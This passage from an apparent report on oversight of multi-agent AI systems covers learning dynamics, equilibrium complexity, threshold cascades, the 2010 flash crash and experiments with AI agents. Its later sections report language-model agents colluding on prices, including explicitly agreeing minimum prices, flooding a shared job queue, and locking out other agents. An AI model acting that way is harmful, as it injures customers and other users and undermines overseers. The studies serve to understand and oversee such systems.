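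They also explain why the full conjecture may be hard to prove with the usual methods. A typical proof would query the supposed rule at a few chosen points and extract an equilibrium from the answers. But a rule could lead to equilibrium overall while answering each query with an exponentially small step in the direction of Nash's own map. Anyone can already compute that map, so the answers would provide no new information.

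### Learning that carries out a computation

Even when the game and the learning rule are fully known, it may be impossible to predict which strategies the agents will reach. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) shows that the replicator dynamics, a learning rule, can simulate any computer program. The agents' starting strategies encode the program's input, and their later strategies enter a certain region if and only if the program stops with a certain output.

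Andrade and colleagues started with equations that other researchers had built to imitate a universal computer. These equations describe motion on a 17-dimensional sphere. Andrade and colleagues extended them so that nearby paths are drawn to the sphere, moved the system to where all the coordinates are positive, and translated the result into the replicator dynamics of a two-agent game.

No program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Therefore, no general method can decide whether learning agents in such a game will ever enter a given region of strategies. This matters for oversight because the region could represent forbidden behaviour. An overseer who simulated the agents would see if they entered it, but couldn't always tell whether agents that hadn't entered it yet would do so later.

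The result has limits. The construction may need as many as 1.3 × 10¹⁷ actions, though Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would do. It also assumes that agents adjust continuously and with perfect precision. They showed only that multiplicative weights, which updates in separate rounds, can imitate computations of limited length. Whether it can imitate all computations is an open problem.

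Andrade and colleagues conclude that deciding whether learning converges to equilibrium is also undecidable in general, because it is a special case of deciding whether play reaches a region. This conclusion needs a further argument, since a special case can be easier than the general problem, and the regions in their proof represent the outputs of a program rather than the neighborhood of an equilibrium.

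### Chaos and the number of agents

Chaotic behaviour follows fixed rules but is so sensitive to its starting point that tiny differences soon lead to very different paths. It can arise in very small games. In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied two agents learning rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement. *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* reports that they found the agents' path could be simple or complex depending on where the agents started, and that it was chaotic in the zero-sum version.

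Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, asked how common such behaviour is and what happens as agents are added. Their agents keep a score for each action and choose actions with probability proportional to e^(β × score). After each round,

new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff the action would have earned

If α is zero, the agents remember everything and the rule is multiplicative weights with η = β. A larger α makes them forget faster. Economists have found that a more general version of this rule describes fairly well how people learn simple games.

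Sanders and colleagues drew the payoffs at random and varied how far the agents' interests conflicted, from zero-sum to independent. They simulated two agents with 50 actions each, three with 12, four with 6 and five with 4, which were about the largest games they could compute. For each setting, they ran the agents from 500 random starting points and checked whether the agents always settled at the same strategies.

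Agents that forgot quickly usually settled at a fixed point. Agents with long memories and competing interests mostly behaved chaotically, and the range of settings where this happened grew with the number of agents. In some chaotic runs with three agents, the probability of a single action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. In separate runs where interests were aligned, agents with long memories settled at one of several fixed points, depending on where they started.

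Because large games were out of reach, Sanders and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to calculate what happens when each agent has very many actions. For *p* agents with independent payoffs, learning settles at a single point only if

α/β > √(e × (*p* − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two agents, 3.3 for five and 11.5 for fifty. For a given β, fifty agents therefore have to forget seven times as fast as two. In the limit of very many agents whose interests conflict, learning never settles.

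The calculation scales payoffs so that the difference in payoff between an agent's actions stays about the same size however many agents there are. If payoffs had a fixed range, the other agents' random choices would partly cancel out, and each agent would have less to react to. Real payoffs also have more structure than random ones. For example, the agents in the server game settle easily if they take turns.

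Agents that settle haven't necessarily reached a Nash equilibrium either. Each one ends up playing its actions with probability proportional to e^(payoff × β/α), so it still sometimes plays actions that aren't best responses. The fifty agents can settle only if they barely react to their payoffs. If α/β is 11.5, an action whose payoff is 1 higher than another's is only about 9 per cent more likely to be played.

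Sanders and colleagues also saw runs that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. So even after watching a fleet of agents fluctuate for weeks, an observer can't rule out that it will settle.

According to *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, agents in the chaos that Sato and colleagues found in zero-sum games still earn on average what they would at equilibrium. In games where many agents have similar interests, however, chaos can leave them worse off even on average, because agents that react too strongly can have high regret. This difference matters for shared resources.

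The server game shows a simple form of this problem. Suppose ten identical agents use multiplicative weights with η = 8 and payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. If they start slightly away from an even coin flip, each soon alternates between choosing the first server with probability 98 per cent in one round and 2 per cent in the next. Each agent's average cost is 9.6, compared with 5.5 if all of them flipped coins. With η below 4, the swings die out. An operator who controls the learning rule can lower η, which is easier than computing an equilibrium.

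Groups of people also cycle. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles when people played repeatedly against randomly chosen partners, although the equilibrium predicts no pattern. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* describes six versions of a similar experiment, each with five groups of twelve people who played 100 rounds. Lopsided rounds, where most of a group made the same choice, were more common when a win paid only slightly more than a tie. Evolutionary models predict this difference, but the equilibrium does not, because it stays the same however much a win pays.

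### Models that change the data they learn from

A single model can face the same difficulty if people or other agents react to its predictions. Suppose a model forecasts the load on a server, and agents avoid the server when the forecast is high. If the true load is 8 minus half the forecast, an operator who starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains on the latest load each time sees loads of 8, 4, 6, 5, 5.5 and so on. The forecasts approach 5.33, which is stable because it produces the load it predicts.

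If the agents react more strongly, so that the load is 8 minus the whole forecast, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 8 forever. A stable forecast still exists, at 4, but retraining never reaches it.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) study this feedback for models with many parameters. Its strength, ρ, is 0.5 in the first example and 1 in the second. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1 and can fail when ρ equals 1. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1, even with a simple quadratic measure of error and data that respond linearly to the model.

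The proof needs ρ to exceed 1 by a fixed amount for a coarse approximation, but only by a tiny amount for a very fine one. If the excess is much smaller than the permitted error, a fast method exists. With stronger feedback, any method that learns about the system only by retraining may need exponentially many attempts. This bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

### Whether an intractable equilibrium can be a prediction

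The computer scientist Kamal Jain summed up the case against Nash equilibrium as a prediction by remarking that if your laptop can't find it, neither can the market. This is because a laptop could simulate the market, only more slowly. A thousand agents working in parallel are at most about a thousand times faster than one machine simulating them all, which makes little difference when the work grows exponentially.

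Learning does not guarantee that players reach a Nash equilibrium, although Biggar and colleagues describe a common reply from economists that they eventually will. Many learning rules can fail to reach one, as Shapley's cycle shows, and the others may take too long for it to matter.

Under a rule studied by Peyton Young, each agent switches to a best response with some probability in each round and otherwise repeats its last action. This fixes the problem in the server game, where all six agents on the busier server moved at once. If each moves with probability 1/6, there is a 40 per cent chance that exactly one does, and the agents then stay split five and five.

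The same rule works in surprisingly many games. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) notes that, with three or more agents, no simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, apart from minor exceptions for very small games. But when there are enough agents relative to the number of actions, Young's rule almost surely reaches one in all but a small fraction of these games. This result supports the view that typical games are easy.

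A guarantee that learning agents will eventually reach an equilibrium doesn't limit how long they take. Suppose fifty agents with two actions each have random payoffs and switch one at a time. Each time an agent switches to a new combination of actions, the chance that none of the other 49 could gain by switching is 1 in 2⁴⁹. At one switch per second, they would need about 18 million years on average to reach an equilibrium. Agents whose payoffs have a potential would settle much faster, so anyone who argues that real games are easy has to name the feature that makes them so.

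Requiring only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, helps little when many agents play a general game. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, fast methods guarantee only values of ε close to 1, which are too weak to predict much.

Roughgarden adds that a critic of Nash equilibrium should offer an alternative. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a natural candidate because no-regret agents have been shown to approach it, but it predicts even less than Nash equilibrium does.

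Much of the disagreement is about what a prediction has to cover. Jain's argument is about games in general, but an analyst who cares about one fleet of agents can test the prediction by running them.

Analysts can also use equilibrium to test whether agents' behavior is stable, without having to find an equilibrium from scratch. If the agents are already following fixed strategies, an analyst can check whether any of them could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If one could, and it is able to discover this, their current behavior probably won't last.

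But passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Milionis and colleagues cite results showing that, in effectively all games, an equilibrium in which some agent randomises isn't stable under a large family of no-regret rules that includes the replicator dynamics. Agents that start near such an equilibrium may not return to it.

In the server game, for example, all ten agents flipping fair coins is an equilibrium. But suppose they use multiplicative weights with a small η and one of them leans slightly towards the first server. The others then lean slightly towards the second, which gives that agent a reason to lean further. The agents drift away from the coin flips and towards a fixed split, with five on each server.

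## Explaining why an outcome suddenly changed

If ten agents in the server game drift away from choosing by coin flip, they can settle into any of 252 even splits. With a hundred agents, there are about 10²⁹ even splits, all of them equilibria. An observer who knows that the agents have settled into one of these equilibria knows that fifty are on each server, but not which fifty. *Equilibrium selection* is whatever determines which of several equilibria a group reaches, such as where the agents started or who moved first.

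Which equilibrium the agents reach hardly matters in the server game because every even split is equally good for each agent. In other games the equilibria can differ enormously, and a change too small to notice can determine which one the agents reach. In that case, an overseer who looks for a cause as large as the effect won't find one.

### One agent's threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices that depend on how many others have already made them, such as whether to join a strike or a riot. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before that person does. His main example is a crowd of a hundred people, but the same arithmetic applies to a hundred AI agents deciding whether to adopt a new data format.

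Suppose the agents' thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 adopts the format regardless of the others. The agent with threshold 1 sees one adopter and follows, then the agent with threshold 2 follows, and so on until all hundred have adopted it.

Now suppose an update makes one agent slightly more cautious, raising its threshold from 1 to 2. The agent with threshold 0 still adopts the format, but every other agent now needs to see at least two adopters first. The process stops with one adopter instead of a hundred.

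After the update, it is still an equilibrium for all hundred agents to use the new format. Each sees 99 others using it, and no threshold is higher than 99, so no agent wants to go back. But a single adopter is now an equilibrium too. Before the update, no number of adopters below a hundred was an equilibrium. With 40 adopters, for example, the agent with threshold 40 would have wanted to join if it was outside the group, because it would have seen 40 adopters, and to leave if it was inside, because it would have seen only 39 others.

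The effect of the update therefore depends on when it arrives. If the agents have already adopted the new format, nothing happens. But if the operator restarts the fleet a month later and every agent goes back to the old format, only one agent will adopt the new format again. The restart will look like the cause, even though a restart was harmless before the update.

The average threshold wouldn't help an observer, since it rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing his first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the hundred people are the same. He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what the group does.

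This sensitivity also appears when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Granovetter considered a hundred people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only the standard deviation. As it rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters grows slowly to about six. Just beyond that point, the number jumps to nearly a hundred.

Chance differences between groups can matter just as much. Suppose each crowd of a hundred is a random sample from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. Granovetter calculated that 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so no riot starts. Another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. An operator who draws a hundred agents from the same pool for each job could see similar differences between jobs even though the pool hasn't changed.

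The outcome also depends on who pays attention to whom. In simulations where people gave their friends' behaviour extra weight, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually ended with one rioter instead of a hundred.

These results assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes act against their thresholds, on average about 3 per cent of the time, and can leave after joining. Each group had a hundred members, with thresholds drawn from the bell curve at its critical spread. When members followed their thresholds exactly, almost everyone joined in about a quarter of the groups, and the rest stalled. With occasional errors, practically every group had joined within 25 rounds, because now and then someone joined early and bridged a gap in the thresholds.

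A little randomness in individuals can make a group more predictable. This may apply to language models, whose replies usually vary from run to run. But the effect was much weaker in groups of ten, where there were fewer errors to bridge larger gaps. Errors also set off cascades in some groups that would otherwise have reliably stayed still. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter didn't test his model on real crowds, and their own evidence comes from simulations too.

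### A slow change with a sudden effect

An outcome can also jump when conditions change gradually for everyone. Suppose many agents choose between data formats A and B, and each benefits from using the same format as the others. Let *x* be the share that chooses A, and let *m* = 2*x* − 1, which is 1 if everyone chooses A and −1 if nobody does. For each agent, the advantage of A over B is 1.5*m* + *h*, where 1.5*m* comes from matching the others and *h* is the advantage A would have if the others were evenly split.

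The agents choose noisily, and the larger A's advantage, the more likely they are to pick it. Specifically, an agent picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(1.5*m* + *h*))). The group is in balance when these choices reproduce the share that the agents are reacting to, which happens when

*m* = tanh(1.5*m* + *h*)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For some values of *h*, this equation has two stable solutions, and the group's history determines which one applies.

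| *h* | Share choosing A, if most chose it before | Share choosing A, if few chose it before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 18% |
| 0 | 93% | 7% |
| −0.2 | 82% | 4% |
| −0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Suppose 93 per cent of the agents use A and the operator slowly raises the price of A, which lowers *h* from 0. The share using A falls to 82 per cent when *h* is −0.2 and to 79 per cent when *h* is about −0.21. Even a tiny further increase in the price then makes the share drop to 4 per cent.

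Undoing the last price increase doesn't bring the agents back to A. Once most agents have left A, the share choosing it stays at 4 per cent at *h* = −0.2. Most agents return only after the operator raises *h* past +0.21, which makes A clearly better than B.

The collapse happens because departures cause further departures. When a few agents leave A, others react by leaving too, and this further loss is 1.5 × (1 − *m*²) times the original one. This factor is about 0.4 when 93 per cent use A, so the losses quickly die out. At 79 per cent it reaches 1, so each loss leads to another of the same size.

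This is an equilibrium of noisy choice, not an exact Nash equilibrium. Just before the collapse, A is still the better format for every agent, so the 21 per cent that use B would gain by switching. The exact version of the game has two Nash equilibria for any *h* between −1.5 and 1.5, one where everyone uses A and one where everyone uses B. Neither changes at *h* = −0.21, so an analyst who computed both would get no warning of the collapse.

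Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, found that a general family of such models has several equilibria once the influence of other people's choices exceeds a threshold. In the equation above, that threshold is 1. If the coefficient were 1 or less instead of 1.5, the equation would have only one solution for each *h*, and the share would change without a jump.

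Some evidence suggests that real groups exceed the threshold. *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Bisin, Moro and Topa, 2011) fitted a model of social influence to data on teenage smoking. It found strong effects within schools and among friends, and the fitted model very often had more than one equilibrium. This evidence is indirect because a school has only one smoking rate at a time, so the other equilibria come from the model.

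In a two-agent zero-sum game, an agent's expected payoff can't jump like this, because it is the same in every equilibrium. If no entry in the payoff table changes by more than 0.01, the expected payoff can't change by more than 0.01 either. A sudden large change in equilibrium payoffs therefore means that the game has changed a lot.

### Finding out whether another equilibrium exists

To confirm that a group has jumped from one equilibrium to another, an overseer has to know whether the game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard to decide in general. Gilboa and Zemel proved this first. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved it even for two agents with the same actions and payoffs.

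They turn a logical formula with *n* variables into a game. An agent can opt out, or it can name one of three things: a *literal* (a variable together with a value, true or false), a variable alone, or a *clause*, which is a list of literals of which at least one must hold. The payoffs work as follows:

- If both agents opt out, each gets 0. Opting out pays 1 against any other action, and the other agent then gets −2.
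- If both name literals, each gets 1, unless one literal contradicts the other, in which case each gets −2.
- Naming a variable or a clause works like an audit of the other agent. It pays 2 if the other agent names a literal that doesn't belong to that variable or clause, and only 2 − *n* if it names one that does.
- An agent that names anything gets −2 if the other names a variable or a clause.

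The payoffs show that both agents opting out is always an equilibrium. In any other equilibrium, both agents choose at random among the same *n* literals, one for each variable, and each earns 1. The audits enforce this, because if an agent names some variable's literals less than 1/*n* of the time, the other can earn more than 1 by naming that variable. If an agent's literals leave some clause unsatisfied, the other can earn 2 by naming that clause.

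A second equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The overseer can easily find the obvious equilibrium, but a fast way to tell whether another exists could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. The agents earn 0 in the obvious equilibrium and 1 in any other.

Counting equilibria is at least as hard, because the game has one for each solution of the formula, plus the one where both players opt out. The formula "*x* or *y*" has three solutions, so its game has four equilibria. A game built from a formula with fifty variables could have anywhere from one equilibrium to more than 10¹⁵.

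A change can also remove every pure equilibrium, which leaves agents that don't randomise with nowhere to settle. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even under severe restrictions on the game, according to *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011). (With a full payoff table, an analyst can simply check every combination of actions, so the difficulty arises in games with short descriptions.)

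For agents that can coordinate, the more relevant concept may be a *strong Nash equilibrium*, from which no group of agents can gain by changing strategy together. *Pure Nash Equilibria* shows that deciding whether one exists belongs to a class of problems that most researchers believe is harder still.

### Working out which equilibrium the agents would reach

Even a complete list of equilibria doesn't explain why the agents reached one rather than another. Some game theorists have proposed that people pick the most obvious or mutually advantageous equilibrium, and others that people reach one by learning. John Harsanyi proposed a more formal method, the *tracing procedure*, in 1975 and later developed it with Reinhard Selten.

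The tracing procedure starts with an artificial game in which each agent acts on fixed beliefs about the others, so its best action doesn't depend on what they really do. It then gradually replaces this game with the real one:

game at time *t* = (1 − *t*) × artificial game + *t* × real game

The artificial game has an obvious equilibrium, and the procedure follows it as *t* goes from 0 to 1. For almost all games, this leads to exactly one equilibrium of the real game.

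The difficulty is that the path can turn back on itself. The data formats example shows this, with *h* in place of *t*. As *h* falls from 0 to −0.21, the share choosing A drops from 93 to 79 per cent. The path then reverses direction, and as *h* rises to +0.21, the share continues to fall, passing 50 per cent at 0 and reaching 21 per cent. There the path turns again and leads down to 4 per cent. A computer can follow the path around both bends, but the agents can't because the price of A keeps rising. When their solution disappears at the first bend, they drop to the other branch.

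In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) mention that people have blamed economic crises on market equilibria that vanish at such bends, and construct examples in which the path being followed reverses direction exponentially many times.

Finding the equilibrium that the tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two agents. The same is true of finding any equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm could return. The proof uses games in which the path follows the line of an End-of-the-Line puzzle, so finding the selected equilibrium means finding the end of that particular line.

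This also makes an explanation hard to check. Suppose someone claims that a group reached a certain equilibrium because the procedure selects it. An overseer can quickly verify that it is an equilibrium, but there is no known short proof that the procedure selects it, and following the whole path may take exponentially many steps.

These are worst-case results about particular procedures, and real agents may not follow any of those procedures. In the server game, where the agents take turns, we can easily work out where they end up if we know where each one starts and the order in which they move.

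### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the prices of many American shares and related products fell and recovered very quickly. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, an index fell about 3 per cent in four minutes, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. Many of the traders were computer programs reacting to one another, so the event is a useful test of how well investigators can explain a sudden change in such a system.

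Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly. Their staff published preliminary findings after twelve days (SEC, 2010). The 104-page final report is dated 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

The report traced the crash to a single large sale of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints one of the report's main lessons, that automating a large sale can cause extreme price movements when markets are already under stress, especially if the program ignores prices. Another is that such programs and other trading algorithms can together quickly drain a market of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much. The report also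 warned that heavy trading doesn't prove that a market is liquid.

The regulators' staff had to reconstruct what happened on the afternoon of the flash crash. ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro Kanjorski comment on flash crash report* (2010) quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, praising them for scouring the data and interviewing market participants. Nothing in this account suggests that the difficulty of computing an equilibrium held them up.

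Researchers went on studying the role of high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of individual futures trades, and the emphasis of their conclusions shifted as they revised the paper. In a version from May 2011, they concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made prices more volatile by how they responded to the selling. In the 2014 version, they wrote that these traders contributed to the crash by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the version published in 2017, they reported that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell.

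These findings are compatible. A program can follow the same rule all day and still make a crash worse, because the same rule has different effects when an unusually large seller arrives. So an investigator who looks only for programs that changed their behaviour could miss some that contributed. Other researchers have focused on market structure, and *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* treats the event as a warning about trading split across many venues.

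The crash fits a temporary shortage of buyers better than a move to a new equilibrium, because share prices recovered quickly. After a move like that, the agents in the data format example stay at 4 per cent until conditions improve a great deal.

### Four reasons an outcome can be hard to explain

An overseer who can't explain a sudden change may be missing one of several things, and more computing power supplies only one of them.

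The overseer may not know the agents' payoffs. If only one agent in a hundred adopts the new format, the other 99 might all have a threshold of 2, so that one more adopter would be enough to switch them, or they might all have a threshold of 99 and be nowhere near switching. The overseer sees the same outcome in both cases. Testing a sample of agents doesn't solve the problem, because an overseer who tests fifty of them has an even chance of missing the one whose threshold matters.

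An agent may have changed without the overseer noticing. Suppose the overseer measured all hundred thresholds last month, and a supplier has since updated one agent. The records are still correct for the other 99 agents, but an overseer who relies on them will predict a hundred adopters when there will be only one.

The game may have several equilibria. An overseer who knows every agent's threshold after the update can work out that one adopter and a hundred adopters are both stable, but can explain which occurred only from the group's history.

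The last possible obstacle is computation. An overseer might know the payoffs, the updates and the history, and still be unable to work out their consequences in time. But neither the threshold example nor the data format example has this problem. The cascade takes at most a hundred steps to work out, and a pocket calculator can solve the tanh equation. A group can therefore change abruptly and without warning even when its equilibria are easy to compute. (Chaotic learning can also magnify tiny differences, without any second equilibrium.)

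Computation becomes more of an obstacle when many things change at once. Suppose the operator updates twenty agents overnight, and in the morning the new format no longer spreads. The natural test is to rerun the fleet with one update reversed at a time, but this fails if one update raised an agent's threshold from 1 to 2 and another raised a second agent's from 5 to 6. If the operator reverses only the first, the format spreads to five agents and stops, and if only the second, it stops at one. The operator has to reverse both to restore the old outcome.

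The operator could instead reverse all twenty updates and reapply each one alone. That would identify both of the responsible updates here, since either is enough to stop the spread. But it fails if updates do harm only in combination. Suppose two agents originally had a threshold of 1 and the rest had thresholds of 0 and 3 to 99. Raising either agent's threshold to 2 doesn't change the outcome, because the other agent still keeps the cascade going. Raising both stops it at one adopter.

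Twenty updates that can interact in any way have about a million combinations. If each rerun takes a minute, testing them all would take two years.

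## Measuring what groups of AI agents do

Anyone who can run a group of agents can observe what it does without computing an equilibrium. Researchers have done this with groups that set prices, share computing budgets or answer questions together. The results show that tests of single agents are a poor guide to how a group will behave. They don't establish that this is because equilibria are hard to compute, since an equilibrium is easy to find in several of these games.

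### When a high price is also an equilibrium

Pricing experiments usually compare the agents' prices with the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A model of two sellers from Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, helps to interpret this comparison. Suppose each unit costs a seller 1, and in each round a seller sells this many units:

10 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other seller's price)

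If the sellers compete only once, the equilibrium is for both to charge 4, and each earns 18. If both charged 5.5, each would earn 20.25, but either could then earn 22.5 by dropping its price to 4.

If they compete indefinitely, a price of 5.5 can be an equilibrium too. Suppose each seller charges 5.5 until someone drops to 4, and then charges 4 forever. Dropping the price gains a seller 2.25 at once and costs it 2.25 in every later round. It doesn't pay if the seller values each round's profit at least half as much as the profit of the round before. (If sellers can undercut by any amount, the figure is 53 per cent instead of half.)

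Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high in this way without an agreement. Agents that charge more than the one-round equilibrium price may therefore still have reached an equilibrium, but a different one that is better for the sellers and worse for their customers.

### Programs that learn to price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can reach such prices. Their agents used *Q-learning*, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation, usually charges the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random.

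Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that these agents kept prices high with something like a system of rewards and punishments. When one agent cut its price, the other did too, and the punishment faded over several rounds. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports similar results from two agents trained in the same way. Researchers are still examining how the punishment works, for example in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026).

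The agents needed about a million rounds to settle, which would take 114 years at one price change per hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. In those runs, each agent's strategy was a best response to the other's, so the agents had found an equilibrium of the repeated game.

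Results also depend on which algorithms compete. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, lists one experiment in which four sellers still colluded, and another in which a faster learner exploited a Q-learning rival instead of colluding with it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how large the threat is in real markets.

### Language models that set prices

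Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning agents with language models, which don't need a long training period. Two agents set prices over many rounds and couldn't send each other messages. Each saw all past prices and the demand for its own product, but not the formula behind that demand. The researchers told the agents to seek long-term profit and didn't mention collusion. The researchers knew the equilibrium prices for a single round, and the agents quickly reached prices well above them.

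Small changes to the prompt affected the agents' prices. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to what a monopolist would earn. The market was the same in both cases, so an analyst couldn't have predicted the prices from its payoffs alone.

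The researchers also tested why prices stayed high by resetting the simulation to an earlier point and replacing an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had without the change. The main results held for GPT-5.2, a more recent OpenAI model, and the researchers found similar behaviour in auctions.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a program revised the prompt instead. Two sellers shared a prompt that began with no extra instruction, and the program rewrote it after each round of test markets. The final prompt made collusion stable, although the sellers could not communicate directly.

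Keppo and colleagues tested how easily collusion breaks down, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. They prompted some agents to seek profit over a long horizon ("patient" agents) and others to seek immediate profit.

| Sellers | Average price compared with the one-round equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two that want immediate profit | about the same |
| Two patient | 22% higher |
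| One patient, one that wants immediate profit | 10% higher |
| Two with unequal access to data on past prices | 7% higher |
| One patient, one Q-learning agent | 2% to 8% higher |
| Three patient | 36% higher |
| Four patient | 11% higher |
| Five patient | 3% higher |

This experiment is the clearest evidence that computational difficulty does not cause high prices. Before the main tests, Keppo and colleagues checked that their agents could find the one-round equilibrium, and the agents came within 5 per cent of it. The patient pairs could therefore find the competitive price, but they charged more.

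Prices rose further from the one-round equilibrium with a third seller, but with five sellers they were closer to it than with two. A better explanation for the fall is that sellers have more incentive to undercut four rivals, because they can take customers from all of them.

These results partly conflict with those of Fish and colleagues, who found that collusion survived when the sellers used different algorithms. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent prevented sustained collusion, but pairing a large language model with a smaller one barely affected it. So the effect seems to depend on how the agents differ. The mixed pairs also played only 1,000 rounds, which is short for a Q-learning agent that is still adapting.

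Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices alone are weak evidence, because sellers of the same product also match prices when they compete fiercely. The markup over the wholesale cost of 10 matters, but the report doesn't give it. The report also doesn't state whether the agents kept to the minimum prices they had agreed on earlier, and it doesn't compare their prices with an equilibrium.

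Other recent experiments are harder to interpret. Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu (2026), in *Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?*, had four different language models play a pricing game for 1,000 rounds and concluded that antitrust penalties disrupt collusion. But in their payoff table, the penalty applies to the aggressive option, which they describe as cutting prices, so if the agents chose it less often, that wouldn't show that they colluded less. Stanomir and colleagues also cite a more relevant finding by Yao and colleagues (2026), whose language-model agents typically failed to converge to Nash equilibria when they set quantities or divided resources, and instead formed partnerships based on what they saw as fair.

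### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often make similar choices even when they have many options. When 30 agents based on the same model started a software project at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects less similarity in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and don't all run on Claude.

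Similar choices do the most damage when agents should spread out. Suppose each of ten copies in the server game picks server A with probability 90 per cent, perhaps because the instructions list it first. Each then has an expected cost of about 8.4, and a copy that always picked B would cut its expected cost to 1.9. Testing one copy alone wouldn't reveal the problem, since a lone agent has a cost of 1 on either server. Computational difficulty can't explain the crowding, because the coin-flip equilibrium, with an expected cost of 5.5, is trivial to compute.

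In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

This behaviour may have been close to an equilibrium, because an agent that asked less often while the others kept flooding the queue would probably have got fewer jobs through. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also have been close to an equilibrium when they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total rewards. Mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round, so helping such agents find an equilibrium wouldn't raise their rewards.

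Agents with the same goals can also reach very different outcomes depending on the model they use. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or didn't settle at all. An analysis based only on the agents' instructions would have treated all these runs as the same game, though the researchers didn't calculate an equilibrium.

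### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Agents that work for different people may need to share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves all the users with a team in which each user has a separate agent. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each scenario. The table gives average results for two Claude models in three of the settings.

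| Shared resource | Agents in a team | One agent for everyone (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Separate agents that can communicate (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 4 to 16 | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 4 | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 17 to 52 | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

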